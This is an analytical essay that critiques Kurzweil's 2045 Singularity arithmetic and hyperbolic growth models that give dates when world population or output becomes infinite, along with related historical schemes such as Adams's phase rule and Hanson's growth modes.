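Kurzweil's date for human-level AI combines a hardware forecast with a software forecast. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to match the brain's computing capacity by about 2010, and a $1,000 machine to do so by around 2020. His formula alone gives 2023 for the $1,000 machine, but the 2020 date assumes some help from specialised chips and idle computers borrowed over the internet. He expected the software to take about a decade longer than the $1,000 hardware. By the end of the 2020s, computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation.

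Kurzweil thought the software would come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. He reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and that researchers already had impressive models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected them to understand all the regions in detail within two decades. He also predicted that robots the size of blood cells would eventually travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from the inside.

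AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed Kurzweil's reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). It objected that he argues software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware's. His argument therefore doesn't show whether the software will be ready in time. The extra decade is a judgement, much like Vinge's allowance for software trouble.

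In 2001 Kurzweil also described another route, in which people could train very large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. Companies later built large language models in a way much closer to this than to scanning the brain with robots in its capillaries. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it may therefore depend little on the brain scanning on which he mainly based his case for the software.

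### The arithmetic behind 2045

Kurzweil reaches 2045 in a few lines of the 2005 book. The steps are:

1. One human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, or 10¹⁰, therefore do about 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. By 2030 the world will spend at least $1 trillion a year on computation. This is a billion lots of $1,000, so one year's new machines will provide about 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to all human brains.
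4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's spending will then buy 10³⁵.
5. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives 10⁹. The machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

The multiplication is correct. The factor of a billion comes from dividing $1 trillion by $1,000, the amount that by then buys as much computation as all human brains provide.

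The formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2045, and doesn't reach 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. At 2.4 × 10²⁴, the year's new machines would be 24 million times as powerful as all human brains. Kurzweil himself says, in both the 2001 essay and the appendix to the 2005 book, that $1,000 of computing will match the whole human race "around the year 2049". For the new machines to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains by 2045 at the formula's prices, spending would have to grow by about 28% a year from 2030, but he holds it at $1 trillion.

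His figure for the early 2030s, 10¹⁷, is instead too low. The formula gives nearly 3 × 10¹⁸ in 2030, and a few pages earlier he says that $1,000 will by then match a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹. To get from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to his 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, computing would have to double about every five months. His spending figures don't agree either. In the calculation he says the world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, but in the appendix he puts the resources available for it at "already about one trillion dollars", though he may be counting different things.

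The estimate for the brain is also very uncertain. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he preferred 10¹⁶ for reproducing what the brain does, but allowed 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron and connection in detail. He replies that even errors of several orders of magnitude move his dates by relatively few years, which is true under his formula. If the brain is a thousand times more powerful than estimated, the date for the factor of a billion moves only from about 2049 to 2055. If computing power doubled every two years instead, the same error would delay it by twenty years.

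AI Impacts also pointed out that Kurzweil counts the machines produced in a year when he should count all the machines in use. This matters little, because if production doubles every year, the machines from all earlier years add up to no more than the latest year's output, so the total is at most twice his figure.

Together these problems might move the date by several years, which is not much for a forecast made forty years ahead, but the choice of a billion matters more.

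### Why not the 2030s?

Kurzweil expected machines to match the computing capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s. He thought they would use it better because machines can share what they learn, remember accurately and always work at full capacity. He did not consider this the Singularity, however, because it would not yet amount to "a profound expansion of our intelligence". He set the date at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence, an increase he did consider profound.

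AI Impacts objected that it is unclear why the events of the 2030s would not already cause a profound and disruptive transformation. A billion might be a reasonable upper bound, by which something disruptive should have happened, but the argument gives no reason to choose that number. The next table shows when Kurzweil's formula reaches other round numbers if the world spends a constant $1 trillion a year on computation.

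| Computing power added in a year, relative to all human brains | What $1,000 must buy (calculations per second) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10¹⁷ | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10²⁰ | 2034 |
| A million times | 10²³ | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10²⁶ | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 10²⁹ | 2055 |

Someone who considered a thousandfold expansion profound would use the same data to expect the Singularity in 2034. Kurzweil's date of 2045 therefore depends on how much computation he considers impressive, since the trend has no feature that distinguishes that year.

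Kurzweil and Vinge differ mostly over which event to call the Singularity. Vinge used the name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a computer which reaches human level "will necessarily soar past it", because it can add a machine's speed, memory and ease of copying to human abilities. Vinge's Singularity would therefore arrive around 2029 or soon after on Kurzweil's timetable, near the end of Vinge's own window of 2005 to 2030.

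Vinge and Kurzweil still disagree about what follows human-level AI. Vinge thought a very fast takeoff was likely. Kurzweil leaves about sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, during which computing stays on a curve he fitted to machines designed by people. If machines can improve themselves as freely as he says, it is odd that their arrival doesn't change the curve. He could answer that his formula already includes acceleration and that better designers are how it continues, but then machines would have to improve themselves at the rate the formula predicts, which would be a coincidence.

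### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which an exponential trend quickly becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no such point. On a ten-year chart, a quantity that doubles every year looks nearly flat until about year seven and then rises steeply. If the chart is extended to twenty years, the first ten all look flat and the bend appears at about year seventeen, because the vertical axis now has to cover much larger values. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line.

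A double exponential has no particular point where growth takes off either. It bends upwards on a logarithmic scale, but the bend again appears near the end of whatever period you plot. On Kurzweil's formula, someone in 1950 or 2000 could have said that growth had been slow until recently and was about to explode.

Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which a trend "becomes noticeable", so it depends on observers as much as on growth. He illustrates this with a lake where lily pads keep doubling. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered all of it and killed his fish. The last few doublings are special only because the lake has a fixed size, which shows that a curve can cross an important threshold that isn't a feature of the curve itself.

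That is probably the best defence of his position. The human brain provides a fixed threshold, as the lake does, and crossing it might well be momentous. But this supports a date when machines match people, in the 2020s or 2030s, much better than it supports 2045, because there is no natural threshold at a billion times the power of all human brains.

Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite and will only look like a break in history to people without enhanced minds. Those who merge with the technology may keep up with it, as in Michael Lorrey's image of a horizon. Kurzweil is also less pessimistic about prediction than Vinge was. He finds it difficult but not impossible to see past the event horizon, and thinks that people can already make meaningful statements about life beyond it.

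### Computing power is not intelligence

In step 5 above, Kurzweil moves from calculations per second to "intelligence" without any argument, though he knows that they are different. In 2001 he called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. In 2005 he gave the example of a one-kilogram rock, whose atoms change state so often that they represent about 10⁴² calculations per second, far more than all human brains combined. But the atoms are arranged more or less at random, so the rock does no useful computing.

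Kurzweil answers that the brain is one arrangement that works, and that people will learn to copy it. He expects that more hardware will then mean more minds, or faster ones. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that understanding of the brain would not grow so quickly, and Kurzweil replied to him.

But even if people do copy the brain, the factor of a billion may be misleading. Hardware equal to a billion humanities could run a vast number of human-like minds, which would surely transform the world but would not necessarily be a billion times as good at any particular task. If every tenfold increase in computation brought only the same fixed step in ability, as in Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle", a billionfold increase would bring nine steps. Those nine steps might still reach far beyond human level, but we can't calculate how far without knowing the size of each step.

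AI Impacts pointed out that machines' particular advantages also don't show whether machines or humans are better overall. A pocket calculator, for example, has perfect accuracy and never tires. Kurzweil's argument is stronger when he adds those advantages to a machine that already has every human ability, because such a machine would clearly surpass us. But the argument then depends on his 2029 forecast, and therefore on software, for which he has no formula.

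### The dates restated, 2024 to 2026

Kurzweil kept both dates when he published *The Singularity is Nearer* in June 2024. A profile in the NZ Herald reported that ChatGPT and recent work on brain implants had persuaded him it was time to restate his claim. He was 76 and had long planned to live to see the Singularity.

In 2005 Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. In his 2024 book he used the word for an event in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons held on remote computers. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he told *The Guardian* that tiny robots would enter the brain through the capillaries and that people would expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he instead described the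 Singularity as the point at which "we no longer have control of AI". It is hard to see how merging with AI and losing control of it could be the same event, unless the people who lose control are those who don't merge.

The factor has also fallen from a billion to a million, while the date has stayed the same. This is not necessarily a contradiction, since a millionfold increase in everyone's intelligence would still be a profound change. But it suggests that Kurzweil is more attached to 2045 than to the figure he first used to calculate it.

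Kurzweil also writes that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book appeared. This is equivalent to a doubling about every 16 months up to 2023, the last year on his chart. His old formula required an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. Growth was slower even than the formula's rate for 2000, which was a doubling about every 14 months. In 2001 he had stressed that the line on his logarithmic chart curved upwards, but in the introduction to the 2024 book he describes it as "roughly straight".

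This matters a great deal for a distant date. If computing power per dollar grows from the formula's 2005 value at the pace Kurzweil now reports, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the 2070s. With spending of $1 trillion a year, even the factor of a million would be reached only around 2060, and ten times as much spending would bring that forward by four or five years. Better algorithms might make up the difference by getting more intelligence from each calculation, but he did not include them when he derived the 2045 date. He nevertheless concludes from the trend that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

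This problem affects the 2029 forecast much less, because 2029 is earlier on the curve and the forecast depends more on software. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site ma.hu reported that Kurzweil still stood by both dates, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

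## Growth equations that reach infinity on a date

Vinge and Kurzweil both needed to know how much computing a mind requires, and neither could be sure. Other writers avoid the question by fitting a growth curve to past world population or economic output. If the curve is hyperbolic, the fit also gives the date when it reaches infinity, without any assumption about machines. Several of these dates fall within a few years of Kurzweil's 2045, which looks like independent support for his forecast.

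### Why more people might mean faster growth

If the number of people, N, grows hyperbolically, then

dN/dt = kN²

Dividing by N² and integrating from a starting population N₀ gives

1/N = 1/N₀ − kt

The reciprocal of the population falls along a straight line, and the population becomes infinite when that line reaches zero, at T = 1/(kN₀). *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) recommends plotting the reciprocal because a straight line has no bend at which slow growth could turn into an explosion. The growth rate at any time is kN, which equals 1/(T − t), where T − t is the number of years left. A population growing at 1% a year on this curve would therefore become infinite in 100 years, and one growing at 2% in 50.

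The economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the equation in 1993. In the version set out by Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, L is population, A is technology and Y is output, and the model makes three assumptions:

1. Output per person, Y/L, stays at subsistence. When output rises, people have more surviving children until everyone is as poor as before.
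2. Y = Y₀(AL)^(1 − α), with α between 0 and 1. Land is limited, so doubling the number of people less than doubles output.
3. dA/dt = BLA. Everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, and each idea builds on what people already know.

Subsistence and limited land together make L^α proportional to A^(1 − α), so population grows (1 − α)/α times as fast as technology, in percentage terms. Technology grows at the rate BL. Putting these together gives

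dL/dt = ((1 − α)/α)BL²

which is the hyperbolic equation again. If α is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports 2% more people, who then have 2% more ideas a year.

Kremer tested this with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. The model also fits the period when seas separated the world's peoples. Technology then advanced fastest in Eurasia and Africa, where most people lived, and more slowly in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This comparison can't be used to predict a date, and it covers only four regions, which differed in more than population. But it tests the mechanism directly, without relying on the shape of a curve.

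Output should reach infinity on the same date as population, but along a steeper curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that from 1 CE to 1973 world output grew roughly as the square of world population, because the surplus each person produced also rose as population grew.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known date of this kind is older than Kremer's model. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the curve that fitted best was

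N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. They let the data choose the exponent, and it came out very close to the 1 of a pure hyperbola. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" attributes the accelerating growth of the human population to communication. Animals that can't communicate compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can form coalitions, and the paper suggests that humanity increasingly acts as a single player in a game against nature, and plays better as it gets larger.

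Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that von Foerster and his coauthors were joking. The date was also von Foerster's birthday. But they were serious about birth control and wanted families to have only slightly more than two children. They didn't expect famine, since food production had always kept up with population. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* highlighted their alternative, in which people are "squeezed to death".

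The table compares the formula's results with the actual population, in billions. The 2020 figure is the one used in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025).

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | a little over 8 |

For about three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Around 1970 it was growing at 2.1% a year, compared with the formula's 1.7%. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The growth rate had already peaked by then, and the population fell below the predicted curve before 2000.

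As of early October 2026, the predicted doomsday is five weeks away, and the formula gives a population of more than 1.6 trillion. Even if the date is moved to 2032 to allow for the margin of error, with the other constants unchanged, the formula gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020, which is still far too high.

The formula also fails in the distant past. By the paper's own calculation, the population would have been one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The curve fitted two thousand years of data well, but it was valid only over a limited range, and the fit did not show where that range ended.

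### A date for a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette, who had previously studied how materials break and how stock markets crash, revisited the problem with data up to 1998. They interpreted the date when the equation reaches infinity as the time of a change of regime.

A simple hyperbolic curve with an adjustable exponent reached infinity in 2078 when fitted to population, in 2068 for the Dow Jones index of American shares and in 2067 for the S&P index. They considered these dates unreliable because the data were so noisy. They then added oscillations that get shorter as the critical date approaches, a pattern they had already reported in stock-market bubbles. The best fit to population then gave 2056, and a second solution 2079.

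They tested the date on eight versions of the population data, most of them made by removing a few points from either end. Seven gave similar results, which they summarised as 2052 ± 10. The version that stopped in 1970 gave a markedly different result. The date therefore seems to depend on some data from after the growth rate had peaked, which is awkward for a method meant to detect the break in advance.

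Their claim that population, output and share prices all point to the same date is weaker than it sounds. They never estimated a date for world output, but tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found that each described the data quite well. They did estimate a date for the Dow, 2053, but kept only fits whose other parameters resembled those of earlier crashes. Under that fit, the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

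Population growth was already slowing when they wrote. They explained that real systems are finite and have friction, so a singularity in the equations is smoothed out in nature. In theory, for example, a coin spinning on a table goes through infinitely many rotations, ever faster, before it stops at a definite moment. In practice, the effects of air and the table's surface prevent this just before the end. Population growth peaked about 80 years before 2052, which is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, so they concluded that humanity had probably entered the transition already.

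This may be right, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Johansen and Sornette count deceleration as support for the hyperbola, but continued acceleration would have supported it too. A physicist who knows the friction on a coin can calculate when the rounding should start. Johansen and Sornette have no such calculation for population, so they can't say whether 80 years is too early.

The date also doesn't indicate what the new regime will be like. They offer several possibilities, including a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets, but artificial intelligence isn't one of them. If growth levels off, the regime will have changed, but in nearly the opposite way to what Vinge expected.

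### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked whether allowing for chance would remove the infinity. Earlier authors had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model, a shock such as the Black Death changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards. He borrowed the mathematics from work on pricing share options.

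His data are estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He fitted the model to them and used it to generate thousands of alternative histories. Among those that start in 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527. In a sample of twenty, one economy reached infinite output before 3000 BCE, while others had not reached it by 5000 CE. Starting from the actual output of 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance in the model that output never becomes infinite is one in 10⁶⁹.

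Roodman doesn't have that much confidence in anything about the world economy, and nobody should. The figure holds only if the equation's form is right and remains right.

He tested the equation by fitting it to the data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low. He concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier pattern implies. So the model does worst on the last great acceleration and on the present, probably the two periods that matter most for predicting another.

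The gap should soon become obvious. A simpler curve that Roodman fitted to the same data, which reaches infinity in 2047, puts output at $500 trillion in 2037. The world economy would have to grow by about 11% a year to reach that level from $74 trillion in 2019. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that his model gives a 50% chance of annual growth reaching at least 30% by 2043.

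Roodman's better argument is theoretical. Standard growth models assume that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. He asked what happens if people can invest in it, as they do in factories and schools. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, labour, capital and skills each rise by as much as the economy produces. If technology stays fixed, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential. If technology rises by the same amount as the other inputs, it multiplies their effect, and output goes 1, 4, 36, 1,764.

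This shows that a model produces steady growth forever only under a special assumption, and that growth readily accelerates once technology responds to investment. But the example also assumes that labour rises with output, which is mostly no longer true, though it was when more food meant more people.

He also added natural resources, which growth uses up. The economy in the model then took off a thousand years sooner and collapsed. He therefore reads his results as evidence that long-run growth is unstable, and expects neither an infinity nor any particular outcome in 2047. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) still gives a median date of 2047. Roodman contrasts this with the more ordinary expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

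### How far the dates move

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change, re-analysed lists of milestones rather than population or economic data. One list, compiled by Theodore Modis and used by Kurzweil, has 27 events from the first stars to the internet. Another, by Alexander Panov, has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. According to earlier results that Bellina and colleagues report, the rate of events in each list follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2029 for the first list and 2027 for the second.

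When Bellina and colleagues fitted the lists themselves, they got 2058 and 2016. The second date had already passed, which they attribute partly to their data stopping 70 years before 2020. For this reason, they call any exact estimate arbitrary. The table lists their other fits alongside those of earlier authors. Nielsen doesn't state his dates, but they can be calculated from his fitted constants.

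| Quantity | Source | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Population | von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 2026 |
| Population | Nielsen | 2045 |
| Population | Johansen and Sornette | 2052 ± 10 |
| Population | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 |
| Output | Nielsen | 1979 |
| Output per person | Korotayev, cited by Bellina and colleagues | 2005 |
| Output | Roodman | 2047 |
| Output | Bellina and colleagues | 2048 |

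Different methods have given dates from 1979 to 2084 rather than converging on one decade, so it isn't surprising that some fall near Kurzweil's 2045. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen gets about 2040 and expects the internet to become a "global brain" for humanity around then.

The dates forecast from population data also move later as time passes. Von Foerster's data ended in 1958, and his date was 69 years later. Johansen and Sornette's central date is 54 years after their data end, and Bellina and colleagues' is 64 years after theirs. This happens because the number of years left on a hyperbola is one divided by the growth rate, and a curve that passes near recent data will have roughly the recent growth rate, which has been between 1% and 2% for most of this period. The world has lately added about 75 million people a year to a population of about 8 billion,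 or 0.94%. A hyperbola that matched both numbers would reach infinity around 2130.

Choosing a different exponent moves the date as well. *End of the world in 2026?*, a physics website with an interactive version of the 1960 formula, points out that an exponent of 1.17 with a doomsday in about 2100 also fits reasonably well.

Bellina and colleagues have a more basic objection to the approach. They theorize that innovations come from combining existing things, which produces hyperbolic growth if time is treated as continuous. But real populations and inventions come in whole numbers, and a model that advances in steps has a finite value at every date. In their stepwise version of the milestone model, the next event comes in 2045 and another in 2065, after the supposed singularity.

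This removes the infinity, but growth could still be explosive. Their own population equation, advanced one year at a time from 2020, reaches about 500 billion people around 2087 and more than a million trillion about five years later. Roodman similarly argues that the time new ideas take to spread would keep output finite, but that output could still become enormous.

They are more convincing when they say that the equations can't predict a slowdown. Nothing in dN/dt = kN² represents food, space or a couple's decision to stop at two children, so something outside the equation could change the growth regime at any time, long before the date or after it. In Bellina and colleagues' curves, for example, the population equation predicts an increase of about 120 million people a year for the early 2020s. They say that this "aligns" with the actual increase of 75 million, though it is 60% too high.

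### Guesses about the distant past

Much of the long record that makes these fits look persuasive is guesswork. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2020 that estimates for the ancient world are too unreliable to show that growth accelerated in proportion to the size of the economy.

Defenders of the fits concede much of this. Roodman quotes a widely used source of population figures, whose compilers write that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Johansen and Sornette mention that statisticians produced the population figures for past centuries with some kind of regression model. If so, that model may have produced some of the smoothness in the data the curves are fitted to.

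Output data add less independent evidence to population data than they seem to. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so for nearly all of the record, output is mainly population multiplied by a nearly constant income.

The handful of rough estimates for the millennia before Christ can't settle whether growth followed one hyperbola or a series of exponentials. Nielsen sees a single hyperbola running through all of human history until about 1950, with growth speeding up year by year and no special acceleration at the industrial revolution. Robin Hanson, who criticized Vinge in 1998, described the same sort of data as three successive exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. *This Too Shall Pass* likewise describes a roughly exponential rise, with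 sharp increases in the growth rate about 10,000 and 300 years ago. On Hanson's account, long periods of steady growth are normal and another jump could come, but no formula reaches infinity on a date.

The evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for hyperbolic growth. World population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million, but only 39 years to double from 3 billion to 6 billion. No plausible error in the ancient figures would make this consistent with steady exponential growth.

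### The broken feedback

Even if Kremer was right about the past, his first assumption, that extra output turns into extra people, stopped being true as countries grew richer and couples had fewer children. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. The growth rate of world population has halved since its peak. The blogger Scott Alexander concludes in *1960* (2019) that the slowdown cancelled the singularity.

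The equations show why births matter so much. Kremer assumed that each person improves technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Many economists think instead that ideas get harder to find, which one can write as

dA/dt = BLA^φ, with φ less than 1

If population L is constant, the growth rate of technology A now falls towards zero. If population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows exponentially at the rate n/(1 − φ). But if better technology supports more people, as in Kremer's model, L is proportional to A^m, where m is (1 − α)/α. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + m), and technology reaches infinity on a definite date if φ + m is greater than 1. If α is one third, m is 2, so this happens even when φ is zero.

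The same theory of ideas can therefore produce stagnation, steady growth or an explosion, depending on what happens to the number of people looking for ideas. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this to explain why world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years, while output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the past 150. He attributes the difference to the demographic transition. Higher output used to lead to more workers as well as more capital and technology, but after the transition it no longer led to more workers.

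If AI could do the work of researchers, a richer economy could build more of it, and the number of researchers, human or machine, would again rise with output. Alexander describes this as AI turning money into researchers. Kendiukhov's model of self-improving machines has the same form as the population equation, with machine intelligence in place of people. Open Philanthropy says in its summary of Davidson's report that advanced AI could make the world economy double every two to three years. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

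The reply is sound, but it assumes that machines can replace people in nearly all the work that growth requires. If people still have to run the experiments or approve the results, the number of people will limit the pace of growth, and that number no longer rises with output.

It also gives up the main attraction of the long-run approach, which was finding the break in the data without assuming anything about AI. Before the demographic transition, the curve reflected a feedback that worked through births. It contains no information about when engineers will build a machine that can do research, so it gives no more reason to expect that feedback to return in 2047 than in 2035 or 2100.

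## What "phase transition" means in writing about the future

Johansen and Sornette gave a date for a change of regime but could not describe the new regime. The American historian Henry Adams had tried something similar about ninety years earlier, using physical chemistry. He dated his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" January 1, 1909, and it appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*.

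### Adams's square roots

Adams started from the phase rule of the American physicist Willard Gibbs, which describes how phases such as ice, water and steam can exist together. Water changes phase at a critical point, which depends on its temperature and pressure. Adams supposed that human thought was also a substance, with its own critical points. He replaced pressure with "Attraction", the pull that moves society forward, and temperature with "Acceleration", but kept volume as it was.

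He still needed a formula that would give dates. He tried treating thought like a comet, but a society whose power had doubled ten times in the nineteenth century seemed to him to move too fast for any law about material bodies. So he turned to electricity and what he called its law of squares. Each phase of thought moves at the square of the average speed of the one before, as in the series 6, 36, 1,296. He took this to mean that each phase lasts only the square root of the time the previous one took:

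1. The Mechanical Phase began in 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and ended in 1900, so it lasted 300 years.
2. The Religious Phase before it lasted 300², or 90,000 years.
3. The Electric Phase lasts √300, or about 17.5 years, and ends in 1917.
4. The Ethereal Phase lasts √17.5, or about four years, and brings thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

Adams allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years. The next two phases would then take 20 years and about four and a half years, and the series would end in about 2025. Thought might then settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as water turning to vapour.

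Adams's square-root rule can't be a law of nature, because it gives different dates in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would have ended in 1905 and the Ethereal Phase about eight months later, more than three years before Adams finished the essay. In centuries, the square root of 3 is about 1.73, so the Electric Phase would last until 2073. The series also has no natural end, and Adams put the limit of thought in 1921 only because he stopped counting there. In years, the phases shrink from 300 to 17, 4, 2, 1.4 and 1.2, but each lasts longer than a year, so they could go on forever.

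Adams said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he left physicists to supply the real values. Without those values, the comparison explains and predicts little. A chemist can predict when water will boil by measuring its temperature and pressure, but Adams had no way to measure Attraction, and his Acceleration is the same speeding-up of history that he wanted to explain.

### Spikes, global brains and thresholds

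The Australian writer Damien Broderick called his 1997 book about the Singularity *The Spike*, after the shape of the curve on a chart. On a mailing list the next year, Broderick (1998) explained in *Spike or Swell* that he meant "spike" as a catchy synonym for Vinge's term. He thought the key idea was that exponential change creates "a wall or horizon beyond which we cannot see", and he was uneasy that another member, Dan Clemmensen, had used the word to mean a very swift rupture. Clemmensen (1998) replied in *Re: Spike or Swell* that he should go back to calling the instantaneous version a "phase change", a term he used for the speed of the change rather than the limit on prediction.

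Broderick's horizon doesn't follow from exponential change alone, since an exponential is one of the easiest curves to extend. In Broderick (2001), *Excerpts from The Spike*, he follows Vinge in saying that exponential growth within any one process is bound to saturate. Broderick (2012) describes a succession of S-curves like Kurzweil's, followed by "opacity". But Kurzweil used the same picture to make forecasts. Someone in 1950 could not have described an integrated circuit but might have extended the trend in the price of computation quite well. Predicting opacity requires a further argument, such as Vinge's about minds greater than ours.

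Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, describes the new phase in much more detail. He starts with stigmergy, in which people cooperate indirectly by changing something they share. Most contributors to a Wikipedia article never meet, but each improves what earlier contributors wrote. He thinks the web can also learn from its users by strengthening the links they find useful, much as a brain strengthens connections between neurons. Innovations then spread faster, and some improve the web itself. When innovation becomes, for practical purposes, infinitely fast, he writes, the world enters "a new phase, where wholly different laws apply". He expects a metasystem transition, Valentin Turchin's term for the emergence of a higher level of organisation, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms.

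It is hard to say what one would measure to see this happen. Heylighen estimates that a courier on horseback carried information at about 0.03 bits per second, while fibre-optic cables carry billions. This increase of some 100 billion times in two centuries had not produced a global brain by 2007, when he wrote. The comparison with cells is more promising. Biologists can check that most cells in an animal no longer reproduce independently. For a similar test of the global brain, we would have to identify something that people or firms now do independently and would stop doing.

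Big History, which covers everything from the Big Bang to the present in a single course, divides the past by "thresholds of increasing complexity". OER Project's *An Introduction to Big History* defines a threshold as a moment when particular ingredients, under the right "Goldilocks Conditions", combine into something new and more complex. The historian David Christian's scheme has eight thresholds, and OER Project's *The Ninth Threshold* raises the question of what the next will be. In Big History Project's *Threshold 9 Card*, a classroom exercise, pupils predict the ninth threshold by filling in its ingredients, conditions and new complexity.

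The exercise is not really a test, because we know that conditions were "right" only from the fact that something new appeared. Scholars also disagree about the number of thresholds. In *Profiling 'Threshold 9'*, Joseph Voros compares Christian's scheme, which gives farming and modern industry a threshold each, with that of the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, which puts all of human history into one "cultural" epoch. Bellina and colleagues report that other writers put the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy on one list of "biological phase transitions". Fred Spier, himself a Big History scholar, argues in *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History A Critical Review* that the concept is fundamentally flawed and should be abandoned. Voros concentrates on how much energy is available to support a complex society, which can at least be measured.

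### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson avoids much of this trouble by using the total output of the world economy, which economists can estimate. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (revised in 2000), he fitted 54 estimates reaching back two million years. He treated history as a few growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady rate. A blog post, *Phase Shifts*, uses the term from physics for the changes between these modes.

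Hanson tried two ways of joining the modes. He first added exponentials together, which took four of them. He preferred a formula that needs only three:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of the old and new modes. If a is 1, the formula is a simple sum. The switch is sharper when a is larger and very gradual when a is close to zero. Hanson got a value for a of 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which largely helped farming.

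| Mode | Doubling time, preferred formula | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| A next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 3 weeks to 4 years |

The last row assumes that the next change speeds up growth as much as one of the earlier ones did. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67 million-fold in a year.

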